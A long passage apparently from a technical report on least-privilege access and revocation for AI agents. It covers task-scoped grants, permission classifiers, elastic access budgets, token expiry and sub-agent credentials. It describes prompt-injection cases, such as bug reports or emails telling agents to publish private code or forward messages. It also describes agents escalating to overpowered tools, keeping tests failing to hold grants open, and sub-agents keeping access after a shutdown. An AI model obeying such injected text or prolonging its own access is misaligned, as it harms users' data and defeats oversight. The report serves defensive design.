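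Templates suit recurring work. A coding assistant that could be asked for almost anything would need either many templates or a few broad ones, and broad ones would again allow more access than a task needs. The intersection also can't correct an error that all its inputs share. If the template, the sponsor, the agent's service and the owner all allow the payroll table, the ceiling includes it even if the task doesn't involve payroll.

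Deciding access is harder still for shared agents, because it is unclear whose authority should determine what the agent can access. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. The agent leaks revenue data if it uses Alice's access to answer Bob, but it becomes less useful to Alice if it uses only what both may see. Silverlock treats this problem as unsolved and limits its model to tasks with a single authority, fixed before the task starts.

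### Predicting permissions from the task description

If writing templates by hand is too slow, a program might choose permissions from each task's description. Noyan tested this in September 2026 with a classifier, a program that assigns labels to text. The classifier produces a confidence score for whether the task needs each permission, and the system grants the permissions whose scores pass a threshold.

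The dataset contains 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. A language model generated them, along with labels listing the minimum each task needs from a set of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An expert who independently relabelled tasks agreed almost perfectly with those labels. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

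Noyan measured exposure by giving each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent that holds all of them has an exposure of 31 points. Role limits, which give each department a fixed list of permissions, removed 27.9% of this exposure on average. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. This suggests that limiting permissions by task removes far more unnecessary access than limiting them by department.

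The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a higher score isn't always better. A system that granted nothing would score 100%, but no task would work. Adding the role limits raised the score from 84.2% with the classifier alone, but the whole gain came from two tasks in which the role limits removed a permission the task required.

Noyan's figures also give a rough upper limit on a perfect classifier's exposure score. The real classifier leaves each task with 4.89 points on average, of which 0.53 are unnecessary and 4.36 are necessary. It also removed at least one necessary permission, worth at least one point, from 21% of tasks. A perfect classifier would therefore leave an average of at least 4.57 points out of 31, and could score no more than about 85%. The real classifier comes within about one percentage point of that limit while breaking a fifth of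 the tasks, so the exposure score is nearly useless for distinguishing a good classifier from one that denies too many permissions.

Noyan says the score must be read together with the share of tasks that lack a needed permission. Noyan set a standard for deployment before running the experiments. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged here across the 15 permissions. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six worked examples and no further training.

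| Classifier and setting | Precision | Tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's standard | At least 0.90 | Under 10% |
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 0.915 | 21% |
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 0.941 | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large, most permissive | 0.832 | 16% |
| RoBERTa-large, with a fixed list for external email | 0.940 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.895 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most permissive | 0.697 | 10% |

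No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting requires 80% confidence for the riskiest permissions, 60% for the middle group and 40% for the safest. Its failure rate was 21%, but with only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 14% and 30%.

A better classifier might not help much. One permission, reading a database, accounted for a quarter of the excess grants and about a third of the remaining excess risk. Noyan argues that this permission is too coarse because it covers both harmless and sensitive data, and no classifier can separate uses that share a label. Splitting it by sensitivity should help, for the same reason that a manifest should name a table and not just a database. But each finer permission would appear in fewer training examples, and Noyan found that rare permissions already caused many of the errors.

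Noyan also tested rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files while being able to send requests to the web. When applied after the classifier, these rules had no measurable effect. Without the classifier, they cut the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked legitimate work. In the data and analytics department, 28 of 90 tasks lost web access because the department could also read uploaded files, although none of those tasks needed both. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission of a pair, not when it holds both.

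All 600 descriptions were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier behaves under attack. Noyan expects it to grant too much access if somebody plants malicious text in the description. If the invoice task's description included text from a supplier's email, that text might lead the classifier to add external email to the agent's permissions. An approved template or role limit would cap the damage.

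For now, a classifier seems better suited to drafting permissions than to deciding them. It could propose the grants for a new template for a person to approve. It could also run without blocking anything and record where its predictions differ from the permissions the agent holds. If it wrongly omitted a permission in this mode, a reviewer would spend a minute on the error and the task would continue.

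### Requests for more access during the work

Another way to handle a task that was given too little access is to let the agent ask for more. In the simplest arrangement, a person answers every request, which usually causes approval fatigue. Silverlock compares this to Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many harmless actions that many stopped reading the prompts. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. A more important measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse.

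*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a study in which 205 people in the United States made permission decisions for an imagined personal assistant, such as whether a travel tool could have their passport details. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that the assistant might collect too much.

Over-granting was much more common than under-granting. Nine in ten participants over-granted on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and nobody made the right choice every time. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognized that it wasn't. They were more careful with sensitive data, and even withheld their social security number in 46.3% of the cases that required it. A finance manager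 deciding about company records has different concerns from a volunteer deciding about imaginary ones, but she probably makes some of the same mistakes.

The team then built a model to answer such requests automatically. It predicts a person's decision from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports that the model matched 85.1% of decisions overall and 94.4% of those where it was most confident. Without any earlier decisions from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%. The model could reduce the number of prompts, but it predicts what a person would allow rather than what the task needs. If the person tends to grant too much access, an accurate model will also grant too much.

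Parkinson and colleagues propose a different arrangement, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can get more for a limited time, within limits its owner has set in advance. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of access altogether. All additional access draws on a budget that refills slowly, and the agent asks the owner only when the budget can't cover a request.

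The cost per minute of the borrowed access is

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over the permissions currently on loan. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the agent has come to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the session has already touched. One of the three elements gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. A third would make the cost infinite, so the system simply refuses.

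In the worked example, a coding assistant has to fix a failing build. It has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so it is charged 1.5 units a minute to borrow read access to the code. It reads for six minutes and finds the fault. It then borrows write access too, which raises the combined charge to 14 units a minute, and returns both permissions six minutes later. The total charge is 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have brought the charge to 240 units and let the agent write for more than three times as long.

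In the second example, an attacker plants an instruction in a bug report telling the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant borrows access to one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of its allowance than the last, and too little is left for the ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 private repositories in the middle of a task to summarise bug reports, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. The ceiling stops the assistant from publishing anything, but by then it has had access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each.

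Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and the simulation doesn't test how a real agent would behave. They also note that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not how much harm it does, since a disclosure can take seconds. For permissions whose misuse can't be undone, they recommend either prohibiting them outright or requiring approval for each use.

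The proposal also relies on agents responding to prices. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of that assumption in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models on ToolPrivBench's 544 scenarios and added a label to each tool's description giving the tool's class and a cost out of 10. The labels were not enforced, but they reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that had shown much of it. The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that gave only a response time produced no reduction, so the labels' content caused the effect.

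With most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The model tried each ordinary tool once, received three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry before escalating helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Five of the eight models did so in less than a third of scenarios, even under the best condition.

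Visible costs are therefore worth adding, but they can't replace enforcement. The results also suggest that an agent's request for broader access right after a failed call is weak evidence of need, so whoever answers it should first have the agent retry the narrower tool.

Commercial systems are moving towards temporary access on request. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends just-in-time access to AI agents, so that a role becomes active only for a limited period. In its December update, Microsoft (2026) extended this to roles inside individual applications and made it generally possible for organisations to run their own checks when somebody activates a role. Such a check could confirm that ticket FIN-3107 is still open.

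A related preview, Entra Dynamic Permissions, comes closer to setting scope by task. According to *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026), an agent receives only the access an approved task requires, for as long as the task requires it, and doesn't inherit all the permissions of the employee it assists. The preview also includes rules on separation of duties, according to *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026). Such rules typically stop one identity from performing conflicting actions, such as both adding a supplier and paying it. Products like these can grant and remove access quickly, but someone still has to determine what the approved task requires.

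### Trimming access from observed use

An organisation can also start with a generous scope and remove what goes unused. Silverlock's model does this through its Grant Review Loop, which compares each template with records of the runs that used it. If many successful runs never used a grant, the loop proposes removing it. If the system keeps refusing the same request and the refusals coincide with failed work, the loop may propose adding the permission, provided the task's definition and the resource owner support it. A policy owner decides on each proposal, and any change applies only to later tasks.

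That last condition matters because repeated refusals are, by themselves, weak evidence that a task needs more access. An attacker who controls an agent can make it attempt the same forbidden action until the attempts look routine. If refusals could widen a running task's access, the attacker could get in simply by repeating the request. Under this condition, a person sees the refused requests as evidence, and the agent that made them gets no additional access.

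Parkinson and colleagues suggest a similar process for their baseline. An audit proposes making a permission permanent if the agent has borrowed it in enough of its recent tasks, and removing a baseline permission if it goes unused. They warn that frequent use shows that the agent needs the access but doesn't show that holding it all the time is safe, and that individually reasonable additions can together grant too much access.

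Trimming uses facts about the agent's real work, which neither a template's author nor a classifier has at the start. It is also the natural way to reduce access for agents that already have too much. Nair describes an Entra preview feature that helps administrators find agents with more permissions than they need across connected business applications.

The evidence accumulates slowly, however. If a task needs a certain permission in one run out of a hundred, an organisation has to watch about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it used even once. That takes ten months for a nightly task and almost 25 years for the monthly invoice task. Some rarely used permissions are also important, such as those needed to recover from a failed run or to make an adjustment that finance makes only in December. If a policy owner removed the permission for that adjustment after seeing no use from January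 to November, the December run would fail.

Usage records also can't show whether a task needed the access an agent used. Suppose an agent switches to an administrator's tool whenever an ordinary one times out, as many models in ToolPrivBench did. The records will show regular, successful use of the administrator's tool, and a reviewer who relies on them will let the agent keep it. Before accepting use as proof of need, a reviewer has to ask whether a narrower tool would have worked.

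The first runs are also a problem, because the agent has more access than it needs while the organisation gathers evidence of what the task requires. Silverlock advises starting with a single agent that has a well-defined job, giving it short-lived credentials and an enforced set of tools from the first day, and then tightening its scope based on the record of what it does. Test data would be safer for these early runs where the task allows it.

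### When nobody can know the needs in advance

An agent decides what to do partly based on what it finds, so people may not know at the start which data it will need. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* makes this argument against the kind of permissions that phone users once granted when installing an app. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar argument about general-purpose agents, which can discover new subgoals as they work.

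The objection is right that people can't always predict an agent's exact needs, but they can set a ceiling on its access with less knowledge. Okafor may not know whether the agent will need February's entries to explain a mismatch in March, but she knows it will never have to pay anyone, read the payroll table or write to a supplier. She can rule those out without predicting the agent's steps, and doing so removes most of the ways the task could go badly wrong.

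Needs are also more predictable than the objection implies, at least in broad terms. Noyan's classifier found every permission a task required in 79% of cases, using only the task's description. Real requests, such as "sort out the Hartmann invoice", are often vaguer than synthetic ones, so the figure would probably be lower in practice. Even so, a system could get most tasks right and send the rest to a person.

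Dividing the work can often reduce the uncertainty. The coding assistant in Parkinson and colleagues' example couldn't tell at the start whether it would have to change any code, but six minutes of read access was enough to find out. Similarly, if several March invoices match nothing in the March entries, the invoice agent can list them as mismatches and finish. Okafor sees that they look like late February bookings and starts a second task that covers February. This takes her a few extra minutes, but she decides whether to open another month's records.

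Dividing a task into separately approved steps works poorly when delay does more harm than excess access. An agent restoring a failed payment system at three in the morning can't wait for someone to wake up and approve each step, and nobody can predict which component will fail. For such incidents, the owner can approve broader access in advance, with a shorter time limit than usual and an alert to the officer on duty whenever the agent uses it.

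## Making access end when the task ends

Under its manifest, the invoice agent loses access when FIN-3107 is complete, and at 11:00 at the latest. This rule is harder to enforce than to write down, because the ledger database has no record of FIN-3107, so a token that works during the task still works after it ends.

### Clocks, counts and events

An end condition can be a time limit, a number of uses or an event. A time limit is the easiest to enforce because the issuer writes an expiry time into the token, and any system with a working clock can refuse the token after that time without checking with another system. But whoever sets the limit has to guess how long the task will take. If the token expires at 11:00 and the agent finishes at 09:40, the agent keeps access it no longer needs for 80 minutes.

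A limit on the number of uses works for actions whose total is predictable. G3 allows five messages, and the mismatch list should need one or two. Reads are harder to predict because failed calls need retries, and an agent that uses all 200 reads on 190 invoices can't finish. A use limit also doesn't guarantee that access ends. If the agent posts one message and stops, it keeps permission to post four more indefinitely.

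Ending access on completion fits the purpose best, since the access then lasts as long as the need for it. The weakness is that somebody has to detect the event and report it. If the agent crashes, or Okafor forgets to close the ticket, no report arrives and the access continues. A completion event therefore needs a latest end behind it, which takes effect without any message. The grant ends at whichever comes first:

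end of grant = min(completion event, last permitted use, latest end)

OpenFGA, an open-source system for deciding access requests, supports each of these. It stores permissions as short records called tuples, such as one that lets task 1 call a tool for sending messages. The program that starts the task writes the tuples, and the enforcement point queries them before each call. A tuple can include a condition, which OpenFGA evaluates using values stored in the tuple and values sent with the request.

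| Condition | Stored with the permission | Sent with each request | Passes while |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiration | Time of the grant, and its duration | Current time | The current time is earlier than the grant time plus the duration |
| Maximum call count | Highest number of calls | Calls made so far | The calls made so far are below the maximum |

For G3, the stored values would be 09:00, two hours and five calls. The enforcement point has to supply the current time and count, so the conditions are only as reliable as its clock and counter. Simultaneous requests can exceed the call limit. If the agent has posted four messages and requests two more at once, both requests may carry a count of four, and the channel then receives six messages. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking the remaining quantity and reserving it in one indivisible step, and recording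 requests whose outcome is unknown. If channel_post times out, the message may have appeared anyway, so the counter should treat the call as used until somebody confirms whether it did.

OpenFGA's guide advises deleting all of a task's tuples when the task completes. That deletion can fail, so each tuple should have an expiration condition from the start. The guide's "always allow this" option gives the agent a permission across all its sessions, so deleting one task's tuples won't remove it.

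### Precedents in build services, clusters and secret stores

Engineers solved much of this problem for ordinary software years ago. GitHub Actions, which builds and tests code when developers change it, issues a new token before each job. The job's programs use the token to download code from the repository that holds the job's instructions, or to post results there. The token stops working when the job finishes, or after 24 hours at most. Jobs on GitHub's machines end well before that limit, but longer jobs that a company runs on its own machines can lose access partway through.

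Kubernetes runs software in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that start and stop together. When a pod starts, the software managing its machine requests a token that names the pod and saves it in a file the pod's programs can read. The token typically lasts about an hour, and the managing software replaces it after roughly 80% of that time. Whenever a program presents the token, the Kubernetes server checks that the pod still exists, and it starts refusing the token about a minute after the pod is deleted. An outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time can't detect the deletion, so it accepts the token until it expires.

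When a program requests access to a database, a secret store such as HashiCorp's Vault can create a new database account and return its password with a lease, which sets how long the account will last. The program can renew the lease while it works, up to a maximum that an administrator has set. When the lease runs out, or the program ends it early, Vault deletes the account. Vault has to connect to the database to delete the account, so during an outage the account can remain after its lease ends.

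These systems all tie access to something software can detect, such as a job's exit, a pod's existence or a client's renewals, and none of them checks whether the work is done. They suit an agent best when each task runs in its own job or pod and the orchestrator (the software that starts tasks and tracks their steps) shuts it down when the task ends. If a single pod hosts an agent service that handles hundreds of tasks, the pod may exist all year, and a token tied to it amounts to standing access.

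### Who declares the task complete

The agent, the orchestrator, the user or a check on the result could each decide that the invoice task is over. The agent often has the earliest information, but its claim to have finished is poor evidence. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes temporary permissions when the subgoal behind them ends. PORTICO accepts a test it launched itself, a status change from the orchestrator, or an authenticated decision by a person. If the model writes that the subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the statement but does not change the permissions.

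Ignoring an agent's claim that it has finished a whole task seems too strict, because if the claim is true, access stays open for no reason. Acting on a false claim wastes some work. The system could reasonably respond to the claim by pausing the agent's grants and checking the result, but it should never extend the grants because of the claim.

How much a program can check depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes work that a program can verify, such as a mathematical proof, from open-ended research, which needs expensive human review, and from matters of taste, such as a logo. The invoice task is in between. A program can confirm that every file in the folder appears either among the matches or on the mismatch list, but it can't confirm that all the matches are right. The first check is enough to end access, because it shows that the agent has nothing left to read.

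The agent must not control the evidence used to decide when its grant ends. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that test results and execution histories often come from the very session that would gain authority from them. PORTICO's sample contract gives the coding agent write access to one of the test files, so an agent might keep its grant open by keeping a test failing, until some other event closed the grant. A completion check can also be too easy to pass. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a delegated task can keep its original wording while an easier completion condition replaces the real one. If the invoice check only looks for a message in finance-recon, an empty list posted there will satisfy it.

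Five awkward cases show where each candidate fails.

| Case | Agent | Orchestrator | User | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task crashes | Sends nothing | Detects it if it monitors the agent | Notices a missing list, perhaps hours later | Never passes |
| The task pauses for an answer | Can report that it is waiting | Can suspend the grants | May forget that a task is waiting | Doesn't pass yet |
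| Somebody reopens it next day | May try yesterday's access | Can start a new task | Can decide whether to authorise more work | Has to run again |
| It recurs every month | May treat all runs as one task | Can close each run separately | Tires of confirming | Can serve every run |
| The agent gains by never finishing | Never reports completion | Can stop it at a limit | Notices only by looking | May never pass |

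The orchestrator can detect a crash when an agent's regular signals stop. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a format for status reports in which each agent sends heartbeats at a fixed interval. If none arrives for 2.5 intervals, the server marks the agent unreachable. With a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the orchestrator could end a crashed agent's grants after 75 seconds instead of waiting until 11:00. A hung agent may keep sending heartbeats, so the protocol also has a "stalled" state, which only other components may report.

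An agent doesn't need access to the ledger while it waits for Okafor to explain an odd invoice. The orchestrator can suspend its grants and restore them when she replies, but the pause shouldn't postpone their latest end time. If she replies at 14:00, too late to restore them, the remaining work needs a new authorisation. A task that somebody reopens the next day also needs one. For recurring work such as a monthly reconciliation, Silverlock treats each scheduled run as a new task with its own credential, because a single task covering every run would never complete.

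An agent can benefit from never finishing a task even if it has no motive of its own. Its developers may have trained it to find as many mismatches as possible, or someone may have injected an instruction to keep the ledger open. Only a limit outside its influence stops such an agent. The latest end would not limit the agent if it could get another hour by reporting "still working", so Okafor and Brandt must grant any extension.

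For the invoice task, the orchestrator should close FIN-3107 once the check passes. Okafor can close it sooner. If neither closes it, access ends at 11:00.

### Task states in A2A and MCP

A2A is a protocol that lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another, and its task states could trigger the end of access. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* lists two interrupted states, input-required and auth-required, and four terminal ones: completed, cancelled, rejected and failed. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* also lists submitted and working, and distinguishes a task that finished successfully from one that finished with an error. A simple rule would keep grants active only while a task is working, suspend them in an interrupted state and end them in any terminal state. Failure needs special attention because engineers often write the clean-up step only for tasks that succeed.

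A later copy of *Life of a Task* adds that a task in a terminal state cannot restart. A follow-up request creates a new task that shares a context identifier with the old one. The new task does not regain the old access as long as grants are tied to the task identifier. If an engineer ties them to the context identifier instead, every follow-up request restores that access.

Under A2A, the agent doing the work also reports the task's state, so a "completed" status is unverified, and a crashed agent's task may stay at "working" indefinitely. The orchestrator still needs to verify completion itself and enforce its own time limit.

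The November 2025 revision of MCP introduced tasks as an experimental feature, with the states working, input_required, completed, failed and cancelled. Each task has a "time to live", which sets how long the server keeps the task and its result before it may delete them. It doesn't limit access. In both protocols, a change in a task's state doesn't cancel any credential unless the deployer sets that up.

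### Experiments on removing access

Several designs are meant to remove permissions when a task ends, but few researchers have tested the removal. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSentry, which generates a temporary policy for each task an agent performs on a phone. In a test on an Android emulator, the user asks the agent to register for an app, which requires fetching a verification code from an email. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to an attacker.

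Without AgentSentry, the agent forwards the messages. With it, the policy allows the agent to read email from the expected sender but has no rule for sending email, so the enforcement point blocks the forwarding and the registration still succeeds. This demonstrates narrow scope during a task, but the demonstration includes no attempt to use the permissions afterwards. Cai and colleagues state that AgentSentry withdraws the policy automatically after the task, but they don't explain how the system detects completion.

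PORTICO offers better evidence. In Santos-Grueiro's running example, a coding agent must copy a setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and requests access to the second when it reaches that step. PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that grant. Once the tests pass, the handles disappear from the agent's list of tools, and PORTICO refuses any further attempt to use them.

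Santos-Grueiro compared this with a system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never removed them. Both completed all ten runs and stayed within scope. When the agent then tried to reread a file whose grant had closed, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other system allowed it in all ten. That result follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never removes grants can't refuse access because a grant has closed. In a test that is more informative about agents, a Qwen3-Coder model used a temporary permission once and, after the grant had closed, received a planted instruction to use it again. Across six cases involving files, version control and network access, the forbidden action went through every time under the system without removal and never under PORTICO.

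Removing access also stopped agents from finishing some tasks. In further trials on real code repositories, agents finished 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new one. None of the PORTICO runs went out of scope, but losing a quarter of the tasks would tempt most organisations to switch the removal off. The end condition therefore needs testing before deployment as much as the scope does.

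### Calculating leftover access

Leftover access is access that still works after the task has ended. When a system can't cancel a token early, the token's expiry determines how much there is:

leftover access = max(0, issue time + lifetime − completion time)

The issue time is that of the last token the agent received. Taking the maximum with zero keeps leftover access from being negative when that token expires before the task is complete.

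Suppose the invoice agent gets 15-minute tokens, and its runtime renews them every 12 minutes from 09:00. When the task ends at 09:40, the earlier tokens have expired, but the one issued at 09:36 works until 09:51. The agent therefore keeps its access for 11 minutes after the task ends.

The time left on the token depends on when the task ends between renewals. The token has almost 15 minutes left if the task ends just after a renewal, and about three if it ends just before the next one. If the task is equally likely to end at any point in the interval, the average time left is the token's lifetime minus half the renewal interval, which is nine minutes here. The table applies this formula to tokens that the runtime renews after 80% of their lifetime, as in the example.

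| Lifetime | Renewed every | Least leftover | Average leftover | Most leftover | Tokens for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 36 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 |

The shortest time that access can outlast a task is also the longest token service outage the task can survive. With 15-minute tokens, the runtime has three minutes after a failed renewal to try again before the agent loses access. An organisation that wants access to end sooner after the task therefore needs a more dependable token service.

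All these figures assume that renewals stop when the task is complete. If the runtime keeps renewing because it has received no signal that the task is over, access continues until the latest end, and possibly beyond. The renewal at 10:48 would produce a token valid until 11:03, so the issuer has to shorten that token to 12 minutes to follow Silverlock's rule that renewal cannot extend a task's maximum lifetime.

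The formula also measures only how long the credential admits new requests. Work a system has already accepted may take effect later. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested Kafka, software that passes messages between programs. A request that had already passed its permission check could still write data after every server in the test had applied the revocation. Similarly, if the invoice agent's last message is in a queue at 09:51, it may appear in the channel after the token has expired. The orchestrator should therefore wait for pending work to finish, or cancel it, before recording the task as closed.

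*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) shows what happens at larger scale, on the web, when credentials outlast the reason they were issued. A website's certificate confirms that the site controls a domain name, but it can stay valid after the owner gives up the name, until it expires or someone revokes it. These leftover periods clustered near 90 days, and revoking the certificate shortened them by a median of 82 days, or 92%. The study also examined Maven Central, a library of Java software where publishers can claim a namespace by proving that they control a domain. It found 4,842 namespaces whose domains had lapsed, a median of 3.5 years earlier.

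### Short lifetimes, repeated approvals and authorisation decay

Short-lived tokens leave little access behind, but a token that expires partway through a task can cause damage by stopping the agent. The invoice agent would only leave some invoices unmatched, but an agent moving money between two ledgers might debit one and lose access before crediting the other. The orchestrator should check how much time the token has left before allowing a step that must not stop halfway, and save progress so that a new task can continue from there.

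The other drawback of short tokens is that they can require frequent approvals. If Okafor had to approve every renewal, a two-hour task would interrupt her nine times with 15-minute tokens and 29 times with five-minute ones. Surapani and colleagues warn that excessive reauthorisation leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, which would bring back the standing access that short tokens were meant to remove.

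Giving the token and the approval separate lifetimes solves this. Okafor and Brandt approve the task once, until completion or 11:00, and software renews the tokens within that limit. Only an extension needs further approval from a person. A request for an extension should state the task's purpose and what remains to be done, because a prompt asking only whether to renew ledger access gives Okafor no basis for a decision.

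Automatic renewal can keep issuing tokens after the reasons for the approval have changed. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay, where authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The task may be complete, the user may have changed the instructions, the data may have become more sensitive, or hostile text may have corrupted the agent's context. An expiry time doesn't directly detect any of these changes, so the same token may still allow a call that was valid earlier in the task but no longer is.

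The issuer should therefore make a new decision at each renewal. At 09:24, it can check whether FIN-3107 is still open, whether Okafor is still the sponsor and whether Brandt has reclassified the supplier table. In Silverlock's model, a renewal rechecks the task's original ceiling and any restrictions imposed since, and it can't restore access that the task has lost. If Brandt reclassifies the table at 09:25, the old decision still applies for 11 minutes, until the renewal at 09:36. Where that is too long, the enforcement point has to check the current state before each action, or somebody has to withdraw the access early.

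### Sub-agents

When an agent delegates part of its task to sub-agents, somebody has to make sure their access ends too. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a token valid for an hour. The operator sees that the parent is producing faulty code and shuts it down, but the sub-agents continue to submit and deploy code until their own tokens expire.

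A sub-agent's authority comes from its parent's task, so its grant must not outlive the parent's. Otherwise, an agent whose ledger access ends at 11:00 could give a sub-agent access until noon and keep using the ledger through it. Several proposals build this rule into the credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) requires a sub-agent's mandate to stay within the services, actions and expiry of its parent's mandate. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a draft standard that lapsed in September 2026, proposed a similar rule.

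Capping a sub-agent's expiry time ends its access on schedule, but not when the parent finishes early. If the parent finishes at 09:40, a sub-agent whose token runs until 11:00 complies with the cap and still has access for another 80 minutes. Its access also has to depend on whether the parent's task is still open. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, retires all of an agent's descendants when it retires the agent.

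Deochake's design gets a similar effect without a message to each sub-agent. The parent regularly signs a heartbeat, and a sub-agent must include a recent one whenever it authenticates. The target system checks the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. When the parent stops signing, its descendants lose access. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, this takes at most about 40 seconds, compared with an hour for the ordinary tokens used as a baseline. In a test with 49 agents at four levels, all of them lost access within the predicted time.

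The heartbeat proves only that the parent is running, not that its task is still open. If a parent finished the invoices and moved on to other work, its old sub-agents would keep their access, so each task needs its own heartbeat, which the orchestrator should stop when the task is complete. The design also cuts off healthy sub-agents if the network fails between them and the parent. Deochake reports that buffering heartbeats, sending them by several routes and allowing a grace period reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% under extreme packet loss, but a longer grace period also lets sub-agents keep access for longer after the heartbeat stops.

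Counts need a shared limit as well. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a task that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item. Both can stay within their own limits while the task exceeds its overall limit. If the invoice agent could delegate G3 and gave two sub-agents five messages each, the channel might receive ten. To prevent this, the sub-agents would have to share a single counter.

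In OpenFGA, a sub-agent can either share its parent's task, which gives it all of the parent's permissions, or have a new task with narrower ones. The narrower task is safer while the work continues, but deleting the parent's tuples at the end leaves the sub-agent's in place, so the clean-up has to follow the chain of delegation and delete both sets.

A sub-agent may also have more than one parent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent that receives authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. When the billing work ends, shutting the task agent down would interrupt the scheduling work, but leaving it untouched would preserve its billing access. The organisation can record separate grants from the two parents, each with its own expiry, so that the billing access ends and the scheduling access continues.

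## Withdrawing access early and recording it

Suppose that at 09:38 the invoice agent tries to post a supplier's bank account number to finance-recon, and the enforcement point refuses the message. Sofia Marques, the security officer on duty, can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction in an invoice. At 09:40 she decides to end all three grants without waiting for 11:00, and at 09:41 she instructs the service that issues the agent's tokens to do so.

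Revocation withdraws a grant before its planned end. Unlike expiry, it depends on a message, and each system continues to accept the agent's requests until that message reaches it.

### What should trigger a revocation

Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, unusual call patterns and a detected injection. The right response depends on whether the event casts doubt on the whole agent or only on a single token or grant.

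| Trigger | In the invoice task | What to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious behaviour | The agent tries to post a bank account number | All grants, since nobody knows what it will try next |
| Changed instruction | Okafor now wants only a count of the invoices | G1, because counting files doesn't require the ledger |
| Departed sponsor | Okafor leaves the company | All grants, until another manager takes over the task |
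| Leaked credential | A token turns up in a log that contractors can read | The token, and any token its holder could obtain with it |
| Change in data sensitivity | Brandt reclassifies the supplier table because of a lawsuit | G1 |

Surapani and colleagues don't list a sponsor's departure as a trigger for withdrawing access, though it is probably the easiest one to miss. Okafor's resignation doesn't change the agent's requests, so monitoring the agent won't reveal it. The personnel system has to notify whoever manages the manifests.

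People outside the security team also need the power to revoke access. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* covers access for outside suppliers working in a customer's account on Amazon's cloud platform, which both the person who requested it and an administrator can end early. Programs on AWS often work through a role, a set of permissions they take on temporarily. To cut off a role's sessions, a person needs permission to change its policy, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. If Okafor lacked that permission, listing her in the manifest under "Who may revoke" would achieve nothing.

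### How a revocation reaches each system

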